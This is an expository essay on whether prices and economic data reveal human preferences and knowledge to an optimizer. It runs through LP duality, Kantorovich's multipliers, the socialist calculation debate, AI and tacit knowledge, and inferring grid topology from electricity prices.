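In *Testable implications of general equilibrium theory*, Chiappori, Ekeland and colleagues (2002) ask when an observer could recover the preferences themselves. Suppose the observer knows how equilibrium prices respond to small changes in what each individual owns. In most economies, that is enough to identify everyone's preferences exactly. If the observer knows only the total amount of each good, and there are at least as many people as goods, any smooth relationship between totals and prices is possible, so the observer learns nothing about preferences.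 The identification result has exceptions, such as people who always divide their spending in the same proportions whatever their income, and it requires far more detail than a purchasing department would have. Still, it suggests that a developer trying to keep human models out of an engineering system should worry more about records of what particular people earn or own than about prices. An optimizer has no general way to infer people's preferences from a price list alone, but it might be able to if the list were combined with those records.

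### Why prices cannot reveal all costly information

The price of a commodity or a share reflects people's preferences and also the information traders have about its future value, which affects the price when they act on it. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980), in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets*, explain why the price cannot reflect all of this information if collecting it costs money.

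In their model, an asset will pay θ + ε. Anyone can pay *c* to learn θ in advance, but nobody can learn ε. For a stock of tin, θ might be the effect of news from the mines. Traders who pay buy more when θ is high, which raises the price, so traders who haven't paid can learn something from the price. If the price revealed θ perfectly, everyone would stop paying to learn it. But then the price would contain no information about θ and someone could profit by paying, so neither situation can last.

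What rescues the market is noise. The supply of the asset varies at random, so uninformed traders cannot tell whether a high price means good news or a small supply. As long as some traders pay and others don't, the share of the variation in θ that the price fails to capture is

(e^(2*ac*) − 1) / *n*

where *a* measures aversion to risk and *n* is the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε. If the two variances are equal and *ac* is 0.05, the price captures about 89% of the variation. Doubling the cost of information reduces this to about 78%. The amount of noise does not appear in the formula. More noise makes information more profitable, so more traders buy it, and the two effects cancel exactly.

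The formula depends on particular assumptions about risk and probability, and Grossman and Stiglitz say they could not prove their broader conjectures in general. The argument about incentives doesn't depend on the formula, but it applies only to information that is costly to get.

Grossman and Stiglitz call a market "informationally efficient" when its prices reflect all available information. Jordan means almost the opposite by the term, using it for a market that communicates as few numbers as possible. His theorem therefore does not support the idea that prices contain everything anyone knows. *Endogenous Information Design and Informational Evolution in Dynamic Economic Systems* (2026) gives the term a third meaning and warns readers not to confuse it with Jordan's.

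The uninformed traders in the model are the closest thing in these theorems to an optimizer that learns. They repeatedly observe prices and the returns that follow, learn how the two are related, and use that relationship to decide how much to buy. A program trained on the same history could do the same. It would represent an estimate of θ recovered from the price, and this estimate would improve its choices, but θ is only a number and doesn't describe mines or strikes.

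## Kantorovich's plywood problem and prices computed inside an optimizer

An optimizer given no prices may still calculate some of its own. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich discovered this while solving a factory problem that involved only machines, wood and time. Engineers from the laboratory of the Plywood Trust brought him the problem in 1938, as Boldyrev and Düppe recount in *Programming the USSR* (2020). In his short autobiography for the Nobel Foundation, *Leonid Vitaliyevich Kantorovich*, he called this start to his work in economics "rather accidental".

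The Trust had eight peeling machines and five kinds of wood. In a day, the first machine could peel 4 units of the first kind or 16.5 units of the fifth. The finished output had to be 10% the first kind, 12% the second, 28% the third, 36% the fourth and 14% the fifth. The engineers wanted to know how to divide each machine's day to produce as much as possible in these proportions. Kantorovich estimates that standard methods would have required solving about a billion systems of equations (*Mathematical Methods of Organizing and Planning Production*, 1939; English translation 1960).

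His solution uses five numbers he called resolving multipliers, one for each kind of wood. Each machine is assigned the kind for which its daily output times the multiplier is largest. Gardner (1990), in *L. V. Kantorovich*, recalculated the multipliers, and the table applies them to two of the machines.

| Kind of wood | Multiplier | Machine 1, units a day | Machine 1, result | Machine 7, units a day | Machine 7, result |
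|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.3678 | 4.0 | 1.47 | 4.0 | 1.47 |
| Second | 0.2287 | 7.0 | 1.60 | 7.0 | 1.60 |
| Third | 0.1839 | 8.5 | 1.56 | 9.0 | 1.66 |
| Fourth | 0.1226 | 13.0 | 1.59 | 14.0 | 1.72 |
| Fifth | 0.0970 | 16.5 | 1.60 | 17.0 | 1.65 |

Machine 7 should therefore peel only the fourth kind. Machine 1 does equally well with the second and fifth kinds, so it divides its day to meet the required proportions, spending about a third on the second and two thirds on the fifth. With no new equipment, the plan produces 4.8% more than having every machine peel all five kinds in the required proportions.

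The multipliers act as prices. If the Trust paid operators 0.3678 rubles for each unit of the first kind, 0.2287 for the second and so on, those trying to earn the most would choose only kinds of wood that the best plan allows for their machines. But as Gardner points out, the engineers' problem doesn't include prices, costs or profits.

### Finding the multipliers

Kantorovich found the multipliers by trial and correction. Gardner illustrates the method with a smaller factory that wants equal amounts of two kinds of wood. One machine peels 10 units a day of either kind, and a faster one peels 20 units of the first kind or 40 of the second. With starting multipliers of 5 and 3, the slower machine scores higher on the first kind (50 against 30) and the faster machine on the second (120 against 100). The factory therefore produces 10 units of the first kind and 40 of the second, which is too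 little of the first. Raising the first kind's multiplier to 6 gives the faster machine a score of 120 with either kind. It can then spend half the day on each, and the factory produces 20 units of both.

Market prices can move in much the same way, with a shortage raising the price of a good until some producer switches to making it. But nobody in this factory buys or sells anything, and a person could do the arithmetic without knowing that markets exist.

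Gardner notes that Kantorovich never turned his method into a procedure that was sure to work, because with many goods it isn't always clear which multiplier to change. The American mathematician George Dantzig later supplied one, the simplex method. The economist Tjalling Koopmans, who shared the 1975 Nobel prize with Kantorovich, explains in *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses* (1975) that methods descended from Dantzig's can compute the best plan and its prices together.

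### A workshop with two scarce resources

Kantorovich's problem can be written as a linear program, in which the objective and the limits are all sums of quantities multiplied by fixed numbers. An invented example shows where the prices come from. A workshop makes *x* brackets and *y* hinges a week. A bracket earns $30 and uses two machine-hours and one kilogram of steel, while a hinge earns $20 and uses one machine-hour and one kilogram. With 100 machine-hours and 80 kg of steel, the workshop's program has to

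maximize 30*x* + 20*y*
subject to 2*x* + *y* ≤ 100, *x* + *y* ≤ 80, and *x*, *y* ≥ 0

The best plan is 20 brackets and 60 hinges, which uses up both resources and earns $1,800.

Mathematicians call this the primal problem. It has a partner, the dual problem, whose unknowns are prices for the resources. If *u* is the price of a machine-hour and *v* the price of a kilogram of steel, the dual is to

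minimize 100*u* + 80*v*
subject to 2*u* + *v* ≥ 30, *u* + *v* ≥ 20, and *u*, *v* ≥ 0

Someone who wanted to buy all the workshop's machine time and steel would have to offer at least $30 for the two hours and one kilogram that go into a bracket, because otherwise the workshop would earn more by making the bracket. They would also have to offer at least $20 for the resources in a hinge. The lowest acceptable offer is $10 per hour and $10 per kilogram, which again comes to $1,800. These prices are the shadow prices of the resources.

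They also prove that the plan is the best possible. For any plan within the limits,

30*x* + 20*y* = 10(2*x* + *y*) + 10(*x* + *y*) ≤ 10 × 100 + 10 × 80 = 1,800

Kantorovich used this kind of proof in practice. Finding a plan by hand could take five or six hours, but with the multipliers an engineer could check it in 10 to 15 minutes.

For any number of products and resources, let **c** list what each product earns, **b** list the stocks of the resources, and the table *A* show how much of each resource goes into each product. With **x** for the quantities and **u** for the prices, the two problems are

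primal: maximize **c**·**x** subject to *A***x** ≤ **b**, **x** ≥ 0
dual: minimize **b**·**u** subject to *A*ᵀ**u** ≥ **c**, **u** ≥ 0

where *A*ᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns exchanged. The strong duality theorem states that if either problem has a best solution, so does the other, and the two totals are equal. A further result, complementary slackness, states that at the best solutions

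*u*ᵢ × (unused amount of resource *i*) = 0
*x*ⱼ × (value of the resources in product *j* − what *j* earns) = 0

Any resource left over has a price of zero, and any product in the plan earns exactly what its resources are worth. Suppose the workshop could also make a latch that earns $25 and uses two machine-hours and a kilogram of steel. Those resources are worth $30, so the plan would include no latches. Koopmans states the same conditions in terms of profit, which is zero for every activity in use and cannot be positive for any available activity.

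Kantorovich proved that his multipliers exist, but according to Gardner he did not discover the duality theorem, which David Gale, Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker published in 1951. His multipliers include only the dual variables attached to the kinds of wood. *On Some Works of Kantorovich, Koopmans and Others* (Charnes and Cooper, 1962) criticizes Koopmans for conflating the multipliers, duality and prices in his introduction to the translated booklet.

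### What a shadow price depends on

A shadow price measures the gain from one more unit of a resource. With a 101st machine-hour, the workshop can make 21 brackets and 59 hinges and earn $1,810, which is $10 more than with 100 hours. With *h* hours, it makes *h* − 80 brackets and 160 − *h* hinges and earns 800 + 10*h* dollars. Neither quantity can be negative, so these formulas hold only between 80 and 160 hours, and the shadow prices are different outside that range.

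| Machine-hours available | Best plan | Price of a machine-hour | Price of a kilogram of steel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 80 | Hinges only | $20 | $0 |
| Between 80 and 160 | Both products | $10 | $10 |
| Over 160 | Brackets only | $0 | $30 |

At exactly 160 hours, losing an hour costs $10 but gaining one is worth nothing. A workshop with 90 hours and one with 150 have the same shadow prices, so no one can tell from the prices alone how much machine time either has.

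Even so, a shadow price can depend on any part of the problem, although, like a market price, it leaves out most of that detail. Kantorovich describes a factory with three milling machines, three turret lathes and one automatic lathe, which must make equal numbers of two parts. The first part's shadow price is twice the second's. It would be 2.67 times the second's if the factory had a second automatic lathe, and 1.5 times if it had nine turret lathes instead of three.

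Facts outside the problem have no effect on the multipliers. If the workshop next door has an idle machine, an extra hour on it is worth nothing there, but the multiplier on machine hours in the bracket and hinge program is still $10. Kantorovich realized that if the ratio between two parts' multipliers differs from one factory to another, the factories may be able to produce more in total by exchanging some of their work. To find these opportunities, someone has to compare the multipliers from both factories.

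People influence shadow prices by choosing the objective and the limits. Gardner suspects that some idea of value lay behind the proportions the Plywood Trust asked for. If so, the multipliers reflect it, but only roughly. In his two-machine factory, the ratio of the multipliers is 2 whether the order is for equal amounts of the two kinds of wood or for three times as much of the first. It falls to 1 if the order is for nine times as much of the second.

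In the Pontifical Academy of Sciences' *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, an economist remarks that road designers may need shadow prices for the lives or time that higher standards would save. Suppose a program minimizes the cost of a road subject to a limit on expected deaths. The limit's shadow price is the construction money that could be saved by allowing one more expected death. The program calculates this price from the limit people chose and the cost of measures such as crash barriers and wider lanes, although the result looks like a judgement about the value of a life.

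### Market prices as inputs

Kantorovich's booklet also mentions a version of his problem in which a factory makes two products and maximizes their total value in rubles. Soviet officials set most prices, so the multipliers would have depended partly on their decisions. In a market economy, the multipliers would depend on whatever shaped the market prices.

Suppose the workshop's $30 and $20 are the market prices of brackets and hinges, and leave its other costs aside. If a bracket sells for *r* and a hinge for *q*, then as long as the workshop makes both,

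*u* = *r* − *q* and *v* = 2*q* − *r*

A building boom that raises the price of hinges to $22 therefore lowers the shadow price of a machine-hour from $10 to $8 and raises that of a kilogram of steel from $10 to $14, even though the workshop's machines and steel haven't changed. Like the price of tin in Hayek's example, the new shadow prices don't show why they changed.

The best plan is still 20 brackets and 60 hinges. From the plan alone, an observer who knew the workshop's methods and the $30 price of brackets could infer only that a hinge sells for between $15 and $30. The shadow prices, $8 and $14, add up to the exact price of $22. Wentworth's test would miss this information because it compares only a program's decisions. The $22 was one of the program's inputs, so the program has learned nothing new about the market, but it has calculated what that price implies for the value of the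 workshop's machines and steel.

Outside prices have an even more direct effect if the workshop can buy more steel. With hinges back at $20 and extra steel at $6 a kilogram, it buys 20 kg and makes 100 hinges. The shadow price of steel is then the market price, $6, and that of a machine-hour is $14. If a strike at an iron mine raised the price of steel to $8, the shadow price of a machine-hour would fall to $12.

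### Valuation without a market

Blume's economics dictionary entry *Duality* attributes the links between quantities and prices to optimization and convexity. Convexity means, roughly, that a blend of two workable plans is also workable. Neither requires a market. Programs that solve linear problems usually calculate shadow prices along with the plan, and in some electricity markets these become the prices people pay. A limit on spending has a shadow price, just as a limit on steel does.

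Not every optimizer produces such prices. Koopmans notes that the theory extends to many nonlinear problems but that economies of scale require different methods. A program that scores complete designs and keeps the cheapest, like the one that chose between two pump brackets, does not need to calculate what an extra unit of anything would be worth. Gardner also points out that only the best plan has prices to support it. For example, making 10 brackets and 60 hinges would leave some machine time and steel unused, so both would have to be priced at zero. But then every product would look profitable, and the workshop should make more.

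Kantorovich soon saw that the same reasoning could apply to prices across a whole economy, which made his work politically dangerous in the Soviet Union. In *Leonid Kantorovich*, a collection of his remarks, he recalls having to explain the multipliers at the edge of an appendix in "semi Aesopian language", the veiled style Russian writers used to get past censors. In his 1959 book he renamed them "objectively determined valuations". Gardner explains that Kantorovich chose "objectively determined" to distance them from Western theories of subjective value, and "valuations" to distinguish them from Marx's concept of value. Boldyrev and Düppe report that the new name was easy to recognize as a way to avoid the word "prices".

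A developer who removed all prices from an engineering system's data might still fail to keep valuation out of it. An optimizer with limited steel and machine time can calculate what each is worth to its objective. But these valuations are much less concerning than a model of people would be, because they are only exchange rates between things already in the problem, and people can influence them only through the numbers the system receives.

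An optimizer solving the plywood problem has the machines' speeds and the required proportions, and calculates what each kind of wood is worth relative to the others. Someone with the same data could also work out how much an extra hour on each machine would add to output. The optimizer has no information about who wanted the wood or why they wanted those proportions.

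## The socialist calculation debate and whether computation can replace prices

When Kantorovich solved the plywood problem, economists had already spent almost twenty years arguing over whether a planner could make similar calculations for a whole economy without market prices. This argument, known as the socialist calculation debate, is also about how much a computer could learn about an economy and where it could get the information, because a planner would need many of the facts that prices reflect.

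### From planning in kind to Lange's computer

Otto Neurath, an Austrian philosopher and economist, had studied how governments run economies in wartime. In 1919 he proposed that a socialist state should plan in physical units, such as tons of coal and hours of work, instead of money. *The Factual Nature of Resource Flow Accounting* traces his confidence partly to Josef Popper-Lynkeus, who had used balances of materials and energy to estimate the resources needed to feed a whole population. Neurath did not want to replace money with another single measure, so an optimizer that minimizes one number is close to the opposite of what he had in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Otto Neurath* lists the need to evaluate by several criteria at once among the subjects of his lasting contributions.

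In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the economist Ludwig von Mises replied that planners without prices could not tell a good plan from a wasteful one. He accepted that people in a socialist state could still swap consumer goods. If smokers exchange one cigar for five cigarettes, the state can learn that rate. But the community owns every machine, mine and stock of raw material. Nobody trades these things, so they have no price, and a planner cannot add up what a railway costs.

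A passage on Econlib makes the same argument about drinking water. A city can bring water through long aqueducts, purify nearby water or synthesize it in factories. All three are technically possible, and only a comparison of money costs rules out the factories. Similarly, a bracket program without a price list could find the best steel shape and the best aluminium shape but could not choose between them.

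*Calculation in-Natura, from Neurath to Kantorovich* (Cockshott, 2008) answers that much economic calculation never involved money. Imhotep, who planned the first pyramid at Saqqara, had to work out how much stone he needed, how many people would haul it and how many bakers and brewers would feed them. He also had to choose a way of raising the stones that did not use too much labor. This was possible because labor was the main limit on the project. Mises had already pointed out that counting only labor fails when a second resource is scarce. Suppose one product takes eight hours of work and two units of a raw material, another takes nine hours and one unit, and each unit takes an hour to extract. Both products require ten hours of labor in total, although the first uses twice as much of the material. Kantorovich's multipliers later offered a way around this by giving each scarce resource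 its own value without any trade.

The Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed a different solution in the 1930s. He argued that a price need not come from a market, because it can be any terms on which people choose between alternatives. In his scheme, a planning board sets a price for every means of production. Managers must treat these prices as fixed, choose the cheapest combination of inputs, and expand output until the cost of one more unit equals its price. The board then raises the price of anything in short supply and lowers it for anything in surplus.

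Suppose (the figures are invented) that at a price of *p*, factories order 140 − 10*p* tons of steel and mills offer 20 + 20*p*. If the board starts at 3, factories order 110 tons and mills offer only 80, so it raises the price. At 5 there is a surplus of 30 tons, so it lowers the price to 4, where orders and supply both equal 100 tons. The board has found the right price by watching shortages and surpluses, without learning why anybody wants steel. Each of Lange's managers takes prices as given and minimizes cost, much like the bracket program.

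Hayek doubted that the scheme would work in practice. According to the introduction to a 1990 edition of Mises's essay, he asked what would motivate the managers and how the board could check their figures without an army of controllers. He went further in a 1945 essay, arguing that finding the best use of resources would be a matter of logic if someone had all the relevant data, but that no single mind ever does.

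Lange last answered his critics in an essay published in 1967. They had said that nobody could solve the thousands of equations a planned economy required. Lange replied, "so what's the trouble?" and claimed that a computer could solve them in less than a second. He described the market as a slow computing device from before the electronic age. But he conceded that some economic processes might be too complex for any computer, in which case planners would have to keep using the market.

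*Calculation, Complexity And Planning* (Cottrell and Cockshott, 1993) describes two conflicting histories of the socialist calculation debate. Prominent economists after the Second World War held that Lange had won. In a later version, which the economist Don Lavoie told most fully, the two sides were answering different questions. Lange showed how to reach equilibrium when technology and tastes are fixed, while Mises and Hayek were concerned with how an economy adjusts and makes discoveries when they change. On Lavoie's account, faster computers are irrelevant because nobody can write down the equations to be solved.

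A planner has to solve the equations, collect the data that go into them, and discover facts that nobody yet knows. A planner could succeed at one of these and still fail at the others, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from treating them as one problem.

### Solving the equations

Cottrell and Cockshott wanted to show that planners could calculate the labor content of every product, including the labor in its materials. Write *l*ᵢ for the direct labor in a unit of product *i* and *a*ᵢⱼ for the amount of product *j* it uses. Its labor content *v*ᵢ is then

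*v*ᵢ = *l*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ₁*v*₁ + *a*ᵢ₂*v*₂ + … + *a*ᵢₙ*v*ₙ

With *n* products there are *n* such equations, which must all hold at once. The iron and coal economy from earlier has two. One way to solve them is to start with direct labor, which is 20 days for a ton of iron and 3 for a ton of coal, and substitute these figures into the right-hand sides. That gives 27 and 5.6 days. Substituting these new figures gives 32.55 and 6.82, and after twenty rounds both are within a thousandth of a day of the exact answers, 39.29 and 8.66.

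The Soviet economy had roughly 10 million distinct products. Cottrell and Cockshott assumed that each step of the calculation would take ten computer instructions and that it would run on a mid-1980s supercomputer executing 200 million instructions a second.

| Method | Steps for *n* = 10 million | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution by Gaussian elimination | *n*³ = 10²¹ | About 1.5 million years |
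| Twenty rounds of approximation | 20*n*² = 2 × 10¹⁵ | About 3 years |
| Twenty rounds, storing only the inputs each product uses | 20 × 100*n* = 2 × 10¹⁰ | About 17 minutes |

The last row assumes that a product has about 100 direct inputs on average, so nearly all of the 100 trillion entries in the full table are zero and the computer can skip them. A planner can use the same kind of equations to calculate how much of everything to make to deliver a given list of final goods. Even the slowest method, the exact solution, is now conceivable. The largest supercomputers exceed 10¹⁸ operations a second, and at that rate it would take about three hours if the machine could run at full speed throughout.

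These counts refute the claim that the arithmetic is hopeless, but only for a fairly simple plan in which each product has one fixed recipe. The computer does not choose between steel and aluminium brackets, for example. It also does not decide what people should have, which Cottrell and Cockshott would leave partly to consumers' purchases. Choosing among many recipes is harder, and economies of scale make it harder still.

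In his foreword to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay, Yuri Maltsev repeats a quip by the Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko that computers would need 30,000 years to prepare a fully balanced and detailed plan for the following year. Maltsev adds that the planning data came from layers of officials with conflicting interests. Better algorithms would not have fixed this problem with the data.

### Collecting the data and codifying tacit knowledge

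Planning for ten million products with 100 inputs each requires keeping a billion figures up to date. The first Soviet input-output table, built in 1960, covered 157 products. Cottrell and Cockshott proposed to gather the rest of the data through cheap personal computers in every enterprise, with spreadsheets of local production conditions and a universal system of product codes. An article by Human Progress objects that people change their behavior once planners start using data about them. Entrepreneurs who fear confiscation invest less and consumers hoard, so the records become less reliable.

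A spreadsheet also holds only what someone can write down, but much useful knowledge is tacit, meaning that people act on it without being able to state it fully. A café manager may sense which customers will put up with a new menu but be unable to explain how they know. Economists long assumed that such knowledge was impossible to collect, but recent work on AI disputes this.

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025), Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens two of the barriers to central control. It turns tacit knowledge into data, for example by learning from recordings of skilled workers. It also lets one decision-maker process far more information than a person can unaided, since conscious human reasoning may handle as few as 60 bits a second. They extend Hayek's examples of local knowledge with a shopkeeper who knows that a customer is loyal to peppermint ice cream. Analysts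 at Walmart's headquarters can now use detailed sales data to know such things better than the shopkeeper does.

Their model is about who should own what. Two managers each run a café, and a headquarters can coordinate them. All three put in effort that no contract can specify, such as learning a neighborhood's tastes, and afterwards they divide the proceeds by a rule called the Shapley value. Under this rule, each party receives the amount its arrival adds to what those present can produce, averaged over every order in which the three could arrive. Because the managers cannot work together without headquarters, half of a manager's reward depends on what she can produce alone, a sixth on what she and headquarters can produce together, and a third on what all three can produce.

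Let *V* be the value that a little more effort adds when a manager and headquarters have only her café to work with. If headquarters controls both cafés, coordination multiplies this by λ. If the manager owns her café and works alone, she gets only a fraction α of it. Leaving out the part of her reward that is the same under either arrangement, her incentive to make an effort is

headquarters owns both cafés: λ*V*/6
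managers own their cafés: *V*/6 + α*V*/2

The first is larger when λ > 1 + 3α. Central ownership is then the better arrangement, because it never weakens the incentives of headquarters. If a manager could produce a fifth as much alone, coordination would have to raise the value of effort by more than 60% to meet this condition.

Hayek's objection can be modelled as a restriction on ownership. Suppose that a café is worthless without local knowledge that only its manager can hold. When headquarters works with only one manager, the other café is useless to them, so λ disappears from the first line. The comparison is now between *V*/6 and *V*/6 + α*V*/2, and the managers should own the cafés. If AI can copy what a manager knows, headquarters can own that knowledge along with the café, so λ returns and the original condition applies again.

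The limit on processing works in a similar way. With *N* similar managers and a headquarters that can handle only *K* cafés at once, central ownership is better if

λ > (*N*/*K*) × [1 + α(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)]

For 100 cafés and α = 0.2, centralizing is guaranteed to be better if λ exceeds about 12 when headquarters can handle ten cafés, or about 1.2 when it can handle all 100. Centralizing can also be better below these thresholds.

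The model assumes that AI can transfer a manager's knowledge and shows what would follow. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig support the assumption with examples from business. In the 1980s, the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies ran a program that used forecasts of customer traffic to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples. The company's co-founder said that a manager's job was to carry out the plan. Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite from 1987, and headquarters staff decided what each store would stock. Across American retailing, the four largest firms' share has risen from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%.

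The company histories are better evidence than the rise in market concentration, because they show software taking over particular decisions. Concentration has many possible causes, and much of the increase came before modern AI. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call the evidence consistent with their argument and say that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful systems. They also expect some decisions to stay local because the situation is rare and there is little data, communication is delayed, or the law requires a human to decide.

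The Mrs. Fields program is especially relevant to domain-restricted systems. Its task was to run a kitchen efficiently, but it relied on predictions of how many customers would come in and when. Those predictions were a crude model of human behavior, which the program derived from customer records, not from the price of flour.

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb disputes the direction of the effect. He points out that tacit knowledge often sits at headquarters, where people understand marketing and supply chains, while a franchise manual already spells out many local decisions. AI that copied the headquarters' skills could let a restaurant owner forecast demand and manage stock without a parent company. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept this possibility but expect coordination to favor the center when the parts of a business depend heavily on one another.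 Goldfarb also questions drawing conclusions about Hayek and socialism from a model of firms, and he is right that a chain of cafés is very different from a national economy.

They disagree about who ends up in control, but both think that AI can turn tacit business knowledge into something a computer can store and copy. For an engineering optimizer, this matters more than who owns the computer. If a company has already converted its buyers' experience into data, it can easily connect those data to its design software, and λ measures what it would gain from coordinating the two.

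### A simulation that gives the planner the data

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) examines a program that compares a planner with two kinds of market in the same artificial economy. Each simulated world has 150 sectors, ten regions and 140 firms. The planner receives a noisy estimate of demand and solves equations much like Cottrell and Cockshott's to decide how much each sector should produce. In the ordinary market, firms adjust output to expected profit over ten rounds, and prices rise with shortages. The second market, or "meta-market", has smoother prices and larger reserves. A separate part of the program scores every outcome on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet demand, inequality, pollution and corruption, and combines the scores using 25 sets of weights.

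| Average loss (lower is better) | Planner | Ordinary market | Meta-market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten training worlds | 0.102 | 0.307 | 0.268 |
| Five further worlds | 0.110 | 0.313 | 0.270 |

The planner beat the meta-market in every world and under every set of weights. In a simulated fuel crisis, it left 8% of essential demand unmet, compared with 78% in the ordinary market and 67% in the meta-market. A search for disruptions that would make the planner lose found none, though the search ran for only 18 steps in each of five types of world.

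Most of the paper explains why these results say little about real economies. The program assigns firms to sectors at random, and in a typical world 61 of the 150 sectors have no firm at all. That is close to what chance predicts, since the expected number is

150 × (149/150)¹⁴⁰ ≈ 59

No firm may enter an empty sector, however high the price rises. The planner sets a production target for every sector and has a rule that raises the supply of essential goods toward 94% of demand. Its score for violating people's rights is fixed at zero.

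The difference in information is just as large. The planner's estimates of demand are off by about 3%, but it has exact data on which industries supply which, how much each can produce and what quality people need. It even receives an average of the hidden local information that Hayek thought nobody could centralize. The firms do not use the table of which industries supply which, and they do not have to buy the inputs it lists. Fernández Salguero concedes that planner and market do "not yet" face "a common discovery problem". Innovation appears only as a penalty, so neither the planner nor the firms can invent a product or find a better process.

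The simulation does confirm that the arithmetic is easy, since ninety rounds of approximation on a table of 2,600 sectors took less than a hundredth of a second. But it gives the planner most of the data and leaves out discovery, so it cannot settle the part of the debate that Hayek cared about most. Fernández Salguero suggests a fairer version in which households, firms and officials each see only their own circumstances, and both the planner and the firms have to search for new technologies.

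### Facts that nobody has yet

Hayek's defenders now rely mainly on his account of competition as a process of discovery. Peter Boettke, an economist at George Mason University, applies this account to AI in *Markets and Machines* (Boettke and Giguère 2026), which argues that the knowledge in a price would never exist without the bargaining that produces it. An AI system can find patterns in past data, but those data may not reflect future tastes and technologies.

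The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* replies directly to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig and gives two examples. The first comes from the economist Israel Kirzner. A mother pays a salesman five dollars for a toy that calms her teething child, then sees that it is only marbles in a clear container, which she could have made from things in her kitchen for less than a dollar. She had all the facts but had not noticed the opportunity. This is a weak example against computers because optimizers are good at trying combinations that people overlook, although someone would still need to specify a calm child as the objective.

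The second example is stronger. Sony's market research found no demand for a tape player that could not record, but its co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman anyway in 1979. People wanted it partly because it existed, so no survey could have measured the demand beforehand. Morita had still noticed people carrying large stereos to the beach and playing music in their cars. A program with the same observations might also have predicted demand for a portable player, but nobody could have confirmed the prediction without selling one.

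AI systems can also learn through this kind of trial and error. If knowledge arises only through use, a system cannot get it from data collected in advance, but it can learn what people buy by offering goods for sale, as Morita did.

Boettke's argument is also about replacing markets, which an engineering optimizer doesn't need to do. The optimizer works inside an economy where people have already bargained and left behind bids, orders, stock records and correspondence. Even if no computer could run an economy without prices, one with these records might still work out why the price of aluminium rose last month. Hayek's defenders may be right about planning, but that wouldn't guarantee that such a system stays ignorant of people.

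How much a design optimizer could learn depends on which side of the calculation debate is right about tacit knowledge. In July 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines cited Hayek to argue that productive knowledge is too local and fleeting for a centralized intelligence to gather, in a *Wall Street Journal* passage that DBx (2026) quotes. An essay from the Cosmos Institute adds that someone always has to decide what to record. A bank might keep the transcript of a meeting about a loan but no record of the handshake or the pauses, which may be what made the manager suspicious. If so, a system trained on the transcripts will miss some of what she knew. But the essay also says that the data reflect the judgment of whoever chose what to measure, so even a partial record contains some information about people.

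Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument suggests that prices may not be the main way for the bracket program to learn about the economy. If a company gave the program its suppliers' messages and order histories, the program could learn about a strike directly, and the price would then add little. Knowledge of the strike would be represented in the program rather than only reflected in the price, so the program could use it when choosing a metal for the next five years. If tacit knowledge is hard to collect, the program would still learn about strikes and tariffs, which people often write about, but would mainly miss the judgment of experienced buyers.

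The planner in Cottrell and Cockshott's scheme stores what goes into every product and calculates how much labor each one takes. Someone with the same tables could work out which industries would suffer if a mine closed. The planner has no record of why people want the goods, of any skill that its informants could not write down, or of products that nobody has tried to sell.

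## Recovering a power grid's structure from electricity prices

American grid operators publish wholesale electricity prices for thousands of locations, often every five minutes. They usually keep the grid's detailed layout private because releasing it would make some attacks easier, as *Differentially Private Obfuscation of Power Grid Dynamics* (2026) explains. Engineers have still managed to estimate parts of grids from prices. Their results are the strongest counterexample to the view that people who use prices don't learn what causes them.

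### Why prices differ from place to place

A grid operator runs a program that finds the cheapest way to meet demand without overloading any power line. The locational marginal price at a node, or point on the grid, is the cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour there. It is a shadow price that people actually pay, unlike those in Kantorovich's plywood problem.

In an invented grid with two nodes, A and B, generators produce power for $20 a megawatt-hour at A and $50 at B. Customers at B want 150 megawatts (MW), and the line from A to B can carry 100 MW. The cheapest plan fills the line and produces the other 50 MW at B. Supplying one more megawatt-hour would cost $20 at A and $50 at B, so those are the prices at the two nodes. One more megawatt of line capacity would save $30 an hour by replacing $50 power with $20 power, so the line's shadow price is $30.

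If the line could carry 200 MW, A would supply everything and both prices would be $20. The prices would be the same with a line of 160 MW or 1,000 MW, so they give no information about its capacity. Even the $30 gap reveals little about capacity, since a full line of 40 MW would produce the same gap.

Prices become more informative with a third node, such as a town C that has no generators, when lines join all three nodes in a triangle. Power sent from one node to another then divides between the two routes according to each line's reactance, a measure of how strongly the line opposes alternating current. If all three lines have the same reactance and the one from A to B is full, the only way to supply an extra megawatt-hour to C without overloading that line is to produce half at A and half at B, so the price at C is $35. If the line from A to C had twice the reactance of the line from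 B to C, only a third could come from A, and the price would be $40.

The price at C therefore depends on physical properties of the lines. *Locational Marginal Prices Obey DC Circuit Laws* (2024) shows that price differences across a grid behave like voltages in a simple circuit. Someone who knows the grid's layout, the properties of its lines, and the location and shadow price of each full line can calculate every price difference. Recovering the grid's structure means doing this calculation in reverse, starting from the prices.

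### From a table of prices to a grid

Kekatos, Giannakis and Baldick (2013), in *Grid Topology Identification using Electricity Prices*, start with a table **P** that has a row for each node and a column for each five-minute interval. Its entries show how far each price is above or below the price at a reference node. Apart from small losses in the lines,

**P** = **G**⁻¹**S**

where **G** describes the grid and **S** describes congestion. The entry in **G** for a pair of nodes is zero if no line joins them, and otherwise depends on the line's reactance. The entries in **S** are zero except at the ends of full lines.

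In the triangle with equal reactances, using A as the reference node, the price differences are $30 at B and $15 at C. Multiplying them by **G** gives

2 × 30 − 15 = 45 at B
2 × 15 − 30 = 0 at C

The 45 is the shadow price of the line from A to B. One more megawatt on that line would allow 1.5 MW of production to move from B to A, which would save $45. The zero appears because no full line ends at C.

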